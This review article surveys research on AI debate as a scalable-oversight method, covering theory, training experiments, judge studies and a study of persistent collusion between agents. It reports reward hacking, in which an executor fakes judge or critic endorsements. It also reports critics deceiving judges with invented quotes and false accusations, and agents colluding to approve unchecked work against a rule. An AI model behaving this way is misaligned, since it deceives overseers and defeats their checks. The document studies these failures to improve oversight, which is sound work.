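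The estimator could give the same estimates for ten subclaims that are all true. An honest prover can therefore lose with a correct argument if the conclusion depends on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dependence with a number ρ (rho). An argument is *ρ-stable* if an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

An argument with ten necessary steps has ρ = 10, because even if each step has only a 10% chance of failing, it can be certain that one of them fails. In the paper's own example, ρ is lower. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, overturning the majority takes an average doubt of 25% about each supporting study, so ρ is 4. Scientific and legal arguments that combine many pieces of evidence may often be stable enough, while mathematical proofs often are not.

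The paper proves that the prover will answer almost every question correctly at equilibrium if it knows the answers to its subclaims and can find a stable argument. At equilibrium, the estimator has adapted to the prover as well as it can, and the prover has chosen its best strategy given that the estimator will adapt. If no stable argument exists, the prover loses even when it is right, which is a safer mistake than winning when it is wrong. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

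The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to reach this equilibrium. To prove that a good estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a procedure for building one, but each step needs the correct answers that the debate is supposed to provide. The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be tiny. It is 1/ρ raised to the power d + 1, where d is the number of levels of subclaims, so with ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/256 of a point. Random variation during training could easily hide such a small signal.

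### A first attempt to train the two roles

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator, but neither learned its role well. Both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model. They debated answers to QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models stood in for the human judge at the end. The researchers updated the estimator in every round of training so that its probabilities would better match the larger models' verdicts. They updated the prover in every fifth round.

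The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without clearly improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and training barely changed its behaviour. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it had access to the passage.

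Guan and Hou say these results don't refute the theory, but they argue that the failure is structural, because incentives that work at equilibrium don't guarantee that training will reach it. That's a fair warning, but the models may simply have been too weak to break down a claim or judge a subclaim, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The debates were also shallow, and the researchers didn't test deliberately tangled arguments. If the prover hardly changed, it can't have learned to exploit the protocol either. The experiment shows that very small models fail at this game, but leaves open whether capable ones would reach the intended equilibrium.

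### Training a capable model against its own critic

In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported better results with the simpler form of debate, in which a critic attacks the whole solution. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. The model played both executor and critic, with different instructions for each role. In each role, it could reason privately before writing the text the judge would see.

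The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged during training. It solved about 67% of the test problems itself. The executor started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so for most of the training a less capable model was judging a more capable one. For each solution, the judge gave eight independent verdicts, and the executor's reward was the share in its favour. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run where they replaced the judge with those answers.

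The earlier example of reward hacking involved the executor trained without a critic. Its accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, assuring the reader that the solution was sound. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

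One problem asked in how many orders a secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch, given that the eighth of nine letters has already been typed. The secretary always takes the top letter from the pile. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed the ninth letter before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The executor assumed that the ninth letter would always come next and answered 128. It also invented several endorsements, including a claim that the critic "can't find flaws", although this version of the game had no critic. The judge repeated the executor's argument and accepted the answer.

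With a real critic, the judge remained about as reliable for much longer. The researchers measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and around 0 for one that can't tell good work from bad. It accounts for both accepting bad work and rejecting good work, so the hypothetical judge at the start, which was right 80% of the time, would score only about 0.22.

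A useful critique could be very short. In one problem, the executor claimed to find the minimum of an expression by assuming that a cubic equation had three positive solutions. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that the equation had only one real solution at the chosen value, so the supposed minimum was impossible. This gave the judge a specific claim to check, and it ruled against the executor.

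### What recovering 45% of the gap means

The researchers compared the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on problems outside the training set:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 77.30% |

The correct answers give a rough upper limit for what a judge's reward could achieve. Without a critic, training fell 4.67 points short of this limit, and debate made up 2.11 of those points:

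(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

So "45% of the gap" is an improvement of about two percentage points. The 45% figure is also uncertain because the researchers trained with the correct answers only once. If that run's true peak were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

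Debate raised peak accuracy by two points. Accuracy under debate also stayed near its peak, while accuracy without a critic kept falling. This stability is more valuable than the higher peak because, on a task with no answer key, a developer couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

Debate was slower, though, because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the executor to write solutions.

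Irving and colleagues had worried that such training might cycle. Both agents might learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies, after which lying would win debates again. To check for this, the DeepMind researchers had executors debate critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Executors and critics both improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of a cycle.

Other changes didn't help. When the judge chose the better of two solutions instead of rating one, the executor exploited the judge even faster. Requiring numbered steps lowered the peak. In preliminary tests, training with a critic that didn't learn, or with draws allowed, did no better than training without a critic. This suggests that the critic has to keep learning as the executor changes.

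### A weaker judge and an added round

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It could probably no longer solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on the agents' arguments.

Without a critic, the executor learned to fool the weakened judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. The executor's accuracy was also lowest without a critic and highest with both a critique and a rebuttal. With both, it was nearly as accurate as an executor trained by the normal judge with a critique alone. Preliminary tests found no benefit from adding a rebuttal for the normal judge.

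This is encouraging for oversight, since people will most need help where they can't solve the task themselves. But the added arguments were often poor. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the executor had misread the question. The executor's rebuttal used bold type, capital letters and accusations. Still, the judge looked more closely at the mathematics when it had both sides.

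### When the critic fools the judge

A critic gets a reward when the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In early tests without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Long critiques apparently convinced the judge more easily. A post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes critics that wrote in bold and capitals and demanded that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", after which the executor's accuracy collapsed.

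This is also judge hacking, although here the judge rejects good work instead of approving bad work. The researchers think debate training will normally produce this behavior unless something restrains the agents. Their main results depend on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but the executor's accuracy held up.

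Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. The standard instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because conceding meant losing the reward. It behaved the same way as a critic that the researchers had told to argue against every solution. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

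A word limit is a crude remedy because a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. The critic may also struggle to convince the judge even when it is right. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the frozen judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic seems better at classifying solutions than at persuading the judge, so a more capable judge might help more than a better critic.

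### Why another team saw judge hacking get worse

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who described their results quite differently. They also trained an executor and a critic (both Qwen3-30B-A3B) on mathematics problems with a less capable judge (Llama 3.1 8B). The executor became more accurate, and its accuracy ended up between that of an executor trained without a critic and one trained on the correct answers. But the judge got worse, because the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh and emotional language.

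In the four-turn version, the critic found an even less honest strategy. It first agreed that the solution looked correct, so the executor had nothing to rebut, and then called it wrong in its final turn. After about 50 training steps, the judge rejected many more correct solutions than before. With a more capable judge, the same thing happened more slowly, and the executor did about equally well with or without a critic. These results come from a single run of each version.

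An executor can improve even while its judge gets worse, because training compares the executor's attempts with each other. What matters is how much more reward a correct solution gets than a wrong one. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic reduces these to 50% and 10%. The judge now rejects half of the correct solutions, but a correct one still gets five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The executor stops learning only if the critic makes the judge reject nearly everything, as seems to have happened in the DeepMind tests without a word limit.

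The two teams therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both found that a critic will bully the judge if it can. The DeepMind researchers conclude that debate reduces judge hacking because their judge stayed reliable longer with a critic than without one. Wells and colleagues saw the judge become less reliable during debate itself, and said this was possibly their most important observation.

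The DeepMind researchers attribute the difference to the tasks. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and recognise most mistakes before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it some room to improve. A critic facing an executor that is usually right can't earn much reward by reporting real mistakes, so false accusations are its best option. Critique length probably matters too. The agents in the Wells experiment could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or almost 600 words, about four times the highest DeepMind limit. Nobody has yet run both setups with the same models, problems and word limits, so the relative importance of these differences is unknown.

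### Both agents have to try to win

DeepMind researchers write in their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debate gives an accurate signal only if both agents try as hard as they can to win. Agents that are already somewhat misaligned could "easily collude in the debate to fool the judge".

The payoffs r and 1 − r ensure that two agents can't both gain reward by cooperating, but they might still collude if one cares about something else more than its reward. A critic that wants to protect the executor, for example, can keep quiet about a serious flaw and accept the loss. The judge may then be worse off than with no critic, because it will probably take the critic's silence as a sign that the work is good. Irving and colleagues also mention an agent that breaks into the software running the debate and changes the rules so that both sides always win.

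The DeepMind researchers want to start with models that are not yet inclined to collude, and then train them with a reward that never makes collusion worthwhile. They would use debate to catch bad behaviour in deployed models only after training those models to debate.

One of their experiments offers limited support for this plan. They told the executor to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes, but training still brought it to about the same peak accuracy as usual. With the weakened judge, this held even when they also told the critic to mislead the judge, although the judge became less reliable. The executor got more reward for solving the problems than for following its instructions, so it learned to ignore them. A goal from earlier training may be much harder to override than an instruction, and the researchers haven't tested that case.

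## How the kind of task changes what judging and debate achieve

The DeepMind researchers and Wells and colleagues both used mathematics problems for training, and their judges could read everything the agents could. Debate's best-known early success came from a task where the agents had read something the judge hadn't.

### When the judge can't read the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two debaters read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the arguments. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked a quote as verified if it matched the text. In the consultancy version, a single agent argued for the right answer half the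 time and the wrong answer the other half.

| | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story got 92.5% right, so debate recovered a little over 60% of the accuracy lost when the judge couldn't read it. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, since training would probably make agents more persuasive.

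But the judge may have benefited mainly from the quotes. Kenton and colleagues point out that judges in these experiments did better with the quotes alone than with both quotes and arguments. Khan and colleagues limit their result to debates with verified evidence. Without such evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell.

### When the judge sees everything but is less able

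A human overseeing a much more capable AI may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them. To study this, Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks. In three of them, the judge could not see an article. Another five, with nothing hidden from the judge, covered college exam questions, graduate science questions, school mathematics, logic puzzles, and questions that invite popular misconceptions. The last task included images that everyone could see.

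Debate beat consultancy on all of them. However, consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so it is more useful to ask whether debate beats a judge answering alone. The debaters were always Gemini Pro 1.5:

| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
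| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, where Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge, there was no clear difference either.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. Of the two judges between them in strength, only GPT-3.5 gained from debate. Its result (p = 0.037) is weak evidence because testing four judges raises the chance of a false positive. Even on tasks where only the debaters could see an article, every judge did better when given the article than when it heard a debate about it.

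The tasks also differed in how debate failed. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw. Six of the 12 questions about misconceptions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer. A better critic would probably not have led the judge to the right answer in many of the logic puzzles, and the ambiguous questions needed rewriting.

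Debate looked more useful when an agent could choose which answer to defend, as an executor normally does. In consultancy, where the agent has no opponent, the judge was as likely to believe it when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. With an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Because the agent chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, rejecting more right choices can cancel or outweigh the gain in overall accuracy. Catching wrong choices still matters if the verdicts are used as training rewards.

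### Expert questions on which the experts disagree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested debate on questions that weak judges were unlikely to answer correctly. They had two pairs of capable models answer expert questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and kept the 620 cases where the models in a pair disagreed and one was right. GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B then judged these cases.

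In debate, each expert had to keep defending its first answer. In another version, two consultants each argued at length without seeing the other's arguments. In the researchers' own method, the experts looked for the point they disagreed on and could change their minds. These are simple averages over both pairs of experts and both judges, calculated from the results for each combination:

| | GPQA | SuperGPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
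|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge alone | 24% | 17% | 17% |
| Debate | 57% | 52% | 38% |
| Two separate consultants | 56% | 59% | 55% |
| Experts resolve their disagreement | 71% | 66% | 49% |
| Always believe the better expert | 63% | 69% | 62% |

Judges score much higher with debate than alone, but most of the improvement comes from narrowing the options to the experts' two answers. A judge that picked between those two at random would get 50%, and on Humanity's Last Exam, debate scored below that.

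Debate matched the separate consultants on GPQA, fell behind on SuperGPQA, and was 17 points worse on Humanity's Last Exam. The models and protocols were the same in all three columns, so the questions must account for most of the difference. Perhaps the judges could follow the arguments and rebuttals on the easier questions but got confused by them on the hardest ones.

Letting the experts resolve their disagreement gave the best overall accuracy, 62.1% versus 49.2% for debate, but the judge contributed almost nothing. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge that Jiang and colleagues examined most closely then accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. The result therefore depends on the experts being honest, as the researchers acknowledge, and the method is vulnerable to the consistent lies that Irving and colleagues warned about.

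### Code and logic puzzles

Debate helps only if the judge can use the critic's argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to work out when this happens. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Software could check the answers to both, and the judge saw the whole problem and the executor's solution.

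In consultancy, the executor then defended its solution. In debate, a critic running on the same model also read the solution, decided whether it was right and argued for that view. No agent had to defend an answer it judged wrong, so consultancy was a fairer comparison here than in the earlier studies.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. The invented judge that got 80% of its verdicts right by approving almost everything would score only 58 out of 100. The next table shows how much higher this score was with debate than with consultancy, along with each model's solve rate when working alone.

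| Executor and critic | Judge | Task | Executor solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

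The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, because the judge then did better under consultancy. The original prompt had encouraged scepticism, which mostly made the judge reject correct solutions.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. To measure this, they compared how accurately the critic agreed or disagreed with solutions and how accurately a judge ruled on them when it saw only the problem and the solution. The critic was clearly ahead in the three pairs where debate helped. In the other two, it was slightly behind (gpt-oss) or ahead by only 0.7 points (the smaller Qwen pair). In all five pairs, the model was better at checking solutions than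 at writing them, so that alone isn't enough for debate to help.

The judge must also check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and recorded how often it had done its own checking:

| Executor and judge | Consultancy | Debate | Debate, critic's opening only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
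| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The two weakest judges checked less once they had a critic to listen to, as though someone else had already done the work.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe examples of both outcomes in *When does debate help a weak judge?* One problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The executor's program treated this as impossible only when s was less than n, but the sum cannot be less than 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

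In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed for n = 0. The judge made a table of checks, in which it wrote that the program handled n = 0 as a special case. The code had no such case and would have printed 4. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. A false acceptance like this is hard to spot from the verdict alone, because the judge's explanation looks like careful checking.

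Where debate helped, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy and left the false rejection rate roughly unchanged. Its verdicts would therefore also make better training rewards.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairs, judges' verdicts after reading only the critic's opening statement matched their verdicts after the whole debate 94 to 99% of the time. A designer who just wants a verdict on one solution can therefore save money by stopping after a single critique. Using the extra computation for a second consultant still produced worse results than debate on the code problems, so the benefit seems to come from having a critic rather than from having more text.

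Five pairs are too few to establish either condition. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so we can't tell whether debate would help if only one of them held. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and general ability could explain both the better critics and the more careful judges. A developer can still test both conditions by giving a critic and a judge a small set of solutions with known answers, comparing their accuracy, and reading some transcripts before using debate on the rest.

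### When a flaw in the work doesn't make the answer wrong

A critic is most useful when the flaws it finds help the judge decide whether the result is correct. A program that fails on one valid input is wrong, but a mathematical argument can contain nonsense and still reach the right answer. Elasky and colleagues saw this so often in trial debates on olympiad problems that they stopped marking mathematics by its final answer. It also happened with problems published in the previous few months, which counted against their suspicion that the models had memorised the answers.

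Debate can still help on such problems, as the DeepMind training experiment showed. But a critic that correctly finds a bad step may lead the judge to reject a correct answer. Marking individual steps would avoid this, if someone can define a correct step.

The task also affects how capable a judge needs to be when there is no debate. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well one model can detect another's errors in that setting. On the college exam questions in MMLU, a judge of the same size from a different family did as well as a much stronger one. More capable judges did better on open-ended trivia, where the judge has to know a fact that the other model doesn't. School mathematics showed no clear trend.

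### Claims the judge already has beliefs about

A judge that is right after a debate may have learned something from it or may have been right all along. To distinguish the two, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded each judge's belief before the debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. For each one, they wrote a true and a false general view, and ten pairs of more specific statements. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that US policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, but it actually restricted an existing market. Each participant chose one statement from a pair, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again.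 About half the participants started with the correct general view, so the researchers could count the people whom debate misled as well as those it corrected.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. In the experiment where each person judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which matches 38 and then 53 people out of 92. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine points above the consultancy group, but with groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

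Combining several people's answers after the debate worked better. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

The AI judges saw debates on the same claims. When the researchers didn't assign them a belief, they started out far more accurate than the people:

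| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Every AI judge except Gemma was still much more accurate than the people after the debate, although the paper's title makes the AI judges sound worse. These judges' training data probably included the relevant facts, so the debate could add little. Gemma's result is more worrying because the debate led it to switch away from correct answers.

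Carro and colleagues also assigned some AI judges a general view that was either true or false. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when its assigned view was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when it was false (13.1% to 8.1%). These results may reflect role-play rather than stubbornness, because the instructions asked the model to judge from its assigned perspective, though they also asked it to change its mind if the arguments were good enough.

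In an earlier experiment, people also did better with debate than with consultancy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on disputed factual claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. People who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. The agents could cite reference sources, so part of the benefit may again have come from giving judges evidence they lacked.

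### Four oversight games at the same capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compared debate with quite different kinds of oversight. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. Elo ratings are also used in chess, and a gap of 400 points means the lower-rated side is expected to win about 9% of the time.

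The researchers had many pairs of models play four games and fitted lines showing how skill at each game changes with general ability. They then estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points above the first overseer. Oversight could proceed in steps, with each model overseeing a slightly more capable one that then became the next overseer, but every step had to succeed.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
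|---|---|---:|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's rate can't be compared directly with those of the other games, because a judge that guesses wins half of all debates, while a player acting at random almost never wins the other games. Debate is less than two points better than guessing here, even though its rate makes it look about four times as safe as any other game.

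How performance in each game changes as models become more capable is more informative. More capable judges did better in debates, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. This held on three of the four sets of questions, and on the fourth, neither side improved much. In Backdoor Code, the attackers improved faster than the overseers, mostly because more capable attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of less capable models. The games are also fairly artificial. In Wargames, for instance, an agent that describes an escape plan may be unable to carry it out.

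### Differences that may not come from the task

The best-supported claim is that hidden information matters. Kenton and colleagues used different models from Khan and colleagues and still found a benefit on the same kind of story questions, but it mostly disappeared when their judges could see everything. Jiang and colleagues also kept the models fixed while changing the questions, although they used small judges that are now well behind current ones.

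Elasky and colleagues tested Gemini and Claude only on logic puzzles, and the Qwen and gpt-oss models only on code, so their results don't show that debate works better on puzzles than on code. Rewording one prompt also halved one of their gains. Carro and colleagues' AI judges all assessed the same claims, so the spread in their results must come largely from the judges themselves.

| Task feature | What debate or a plain judge achieved | Study | What else could explain it |
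|---|---|---|---|
| Judge can't see the text | Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% (AI) and from 60% to 88% (people) | Khan and colleagues | Verified quotes may matter more than arguments |
| Nothing hidden, text questions | Debate beat answering alone for one of four judges and was worse for two | Kenton and colleagues | The judge's ability and its lack of practice at judging debates |
| Expert questions with disputed answers | Debate 49%, two separate consultants 57% | Jiang and colleagues | Small judges, and debaters that couldn't change their answers |
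| Programming problems | Debate gained 7 to 14 points in one pair and nothing in two | Elasky and colleagues | The prompt and the choice of models |
| Grid puzzles | Debate gained 14 to 16 points in both pairs | Elasky and colleagues | More capable models than in most of the code tests |
| Unfamiliar science claims | With debate, people gained 16 points; AI judges ranged from +6 to −25 | Carro and colleagues | Different starting accuracy and prior knowledge |
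| Disputed COVID-19 claims | Debate raised people's accuracy from 63% to 70% | Rahman and colleagues | The agents had sources to cite |
| Exam questions and trivia | A plain judge of equal size was enough for exam questions; a stronger one helped with trivia | *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* | The particular pairs of model families |
| Hidden malicious code | Estimated 10% success for a plain judge at a 400-point gap | Engels and colleagues | An extrapolation from fitted lines, with prompted attackers |

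## What agents carry over when the rules, the reward, the partner or the task changes

Most of the debate experiments used new agents for every question. An agent that works for weeks remembers earlier tasks and how its decisions turned out, and what it learned from them may no longer apply. If it learned to approve unchecked work because that earned points, it may keep doing so after someone corrects the reward. *Sticky Collusion*, by Joshua Cahyono, tests this with pairs of agents that have already begun to collude.

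### Saving a pair's history and changing one thing

The game is a shorter version of the one Luo and colleagues used. Every task is to decide whether a Python function meets its specification, and each agent can send its partner only two messages of at most 200 characters. The complete log, at 2,000 to 24,000 characters, is again too long to send, so an agent can obey the rule only by rejecting.

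Cahyono let each pair play for points until there had been two episodes in which both agents accepted, since one might be a fluke. The software then saved the pair's whole history. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash supplied 15 histories each. Cahyono resumed each of the 45 histories many times, changing one thing each time and usually running five more episodes. Including the comparison groups and some smaller pilots, the study has 1,325 runs.

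Every version of a history starts from the same point and has the same tasks ahead of it. A consistent difference between two versions therefore comes from the change, not from the way that pair happened to start colluding. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards:

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops silently | 78% | 100% | 100% |
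| Reward stops, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops silently, both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Another 15 pairs from each model played ten episodes without ever receiving a reward, and none colluded. So the agents needed the reward to start colluding, but not to continue.

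### Stopping the reward

The notice told the agents at the start of every episode that they would no longer receive rewards and that the rule had not changed. One DeepSeek agent reasoned in private, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." GPT-6-Luna colluded less after the notice, but the drop appeared in only 8 of its 15 histories and could be chance. Also deleting the instruction to maximise reward made no further difference (59%).

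The notice removed the points, but it gave the agents no reason to think their partners had become less reliable or summaries worse evidence. An agent that had concluded from earlier feedback that it could do without the log therefore had no new evidence against that conclusion, although it was still breaking a rule it had just reread.

In 9 of the 30 DeepSeek and Gemini histories, the agents had openly agreed to accept each other's work. One Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". These nine pairs colluded in every later episode, with or without the notice, even though the agreement no longer benefited them. GPT-6-Luna's pairs never made such an agreement but mostly kept colluding too, so collusion can last without one.

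### A penalty and an explanation

The penalty alone did little, which the payoffs may explain. The penalty cancels the 10 points for accepting correct work, so an agent gets nothing whether it accepts or rejects such work. The choice affects the score only when the partner is wrong, since accepting then loses 10 points and rejecting earns 10. Because partners are usually right, an agent would rarely have seen this difference in Cahyono's four episodes.

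The audit message added an explanation that the complete log had never arrived and that accepting without it broke the rule. GPT-6-Luna then colluded less in all 15 histories, DeepSeek in only 6 and Gemini in only 3. DeepSeek and Gemini both still colluded in more than four fifths of episodes. A designer who tested the message only on GPT-6-Luna would have thought it worked well.

### Replacing one of the agents

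Cahyono also erased the memory of just one agent, so that in effect a newcomer took its seat under the same name. The last two rows of the next table count the runs in which both agents accepted in at least two of the next five episodes:

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No reward: remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| No reward: newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
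| Reward continues, one agent new | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Reward continues, both agents new | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Without the reward, no pair colluded after the replacement. But the remaining agent still approved most of the work without evidence, which a supervisor who counted only mutual approvals would miss. When Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna's remaining agents that they had a new partner, it did not change how often they accepted (73%), and none of the 146 reasons they gave for their verdicts mentioned the new partner. They had apparently learned that a summary is enough, whoever writes it. The newcomer had some influence, since the remaining GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often than the 88% and 100% they had accepted with their old partners.

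While the reward was still in place, the newcomer always began by rejecting, but collusion soon returned. It returned faster than it developed between two new agents, except with DeepSeek, whose new pairs collude too quickly for an experienced partner to speed them up. Only Gemini newcomers accepted clearly more often when paired with a colluder than new agents did when paired with each other (49% versus 22%). For the other models, the pair may have been faster only because one member already colluded, not because it taught the newcomer anything.

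Collusion also returned when the newcomer came from a different model family, in 69 of 90 runs. When both agents were new and came from the same two families, it appeared in 38 of 90. The rate depended a lot on the newcomer. With a GPT-6-Luna colluder, collusion returned in 12 of 15 runs when the newcomer was a DeepSeek model but in only 6 of 15 when it was a Gemini model.

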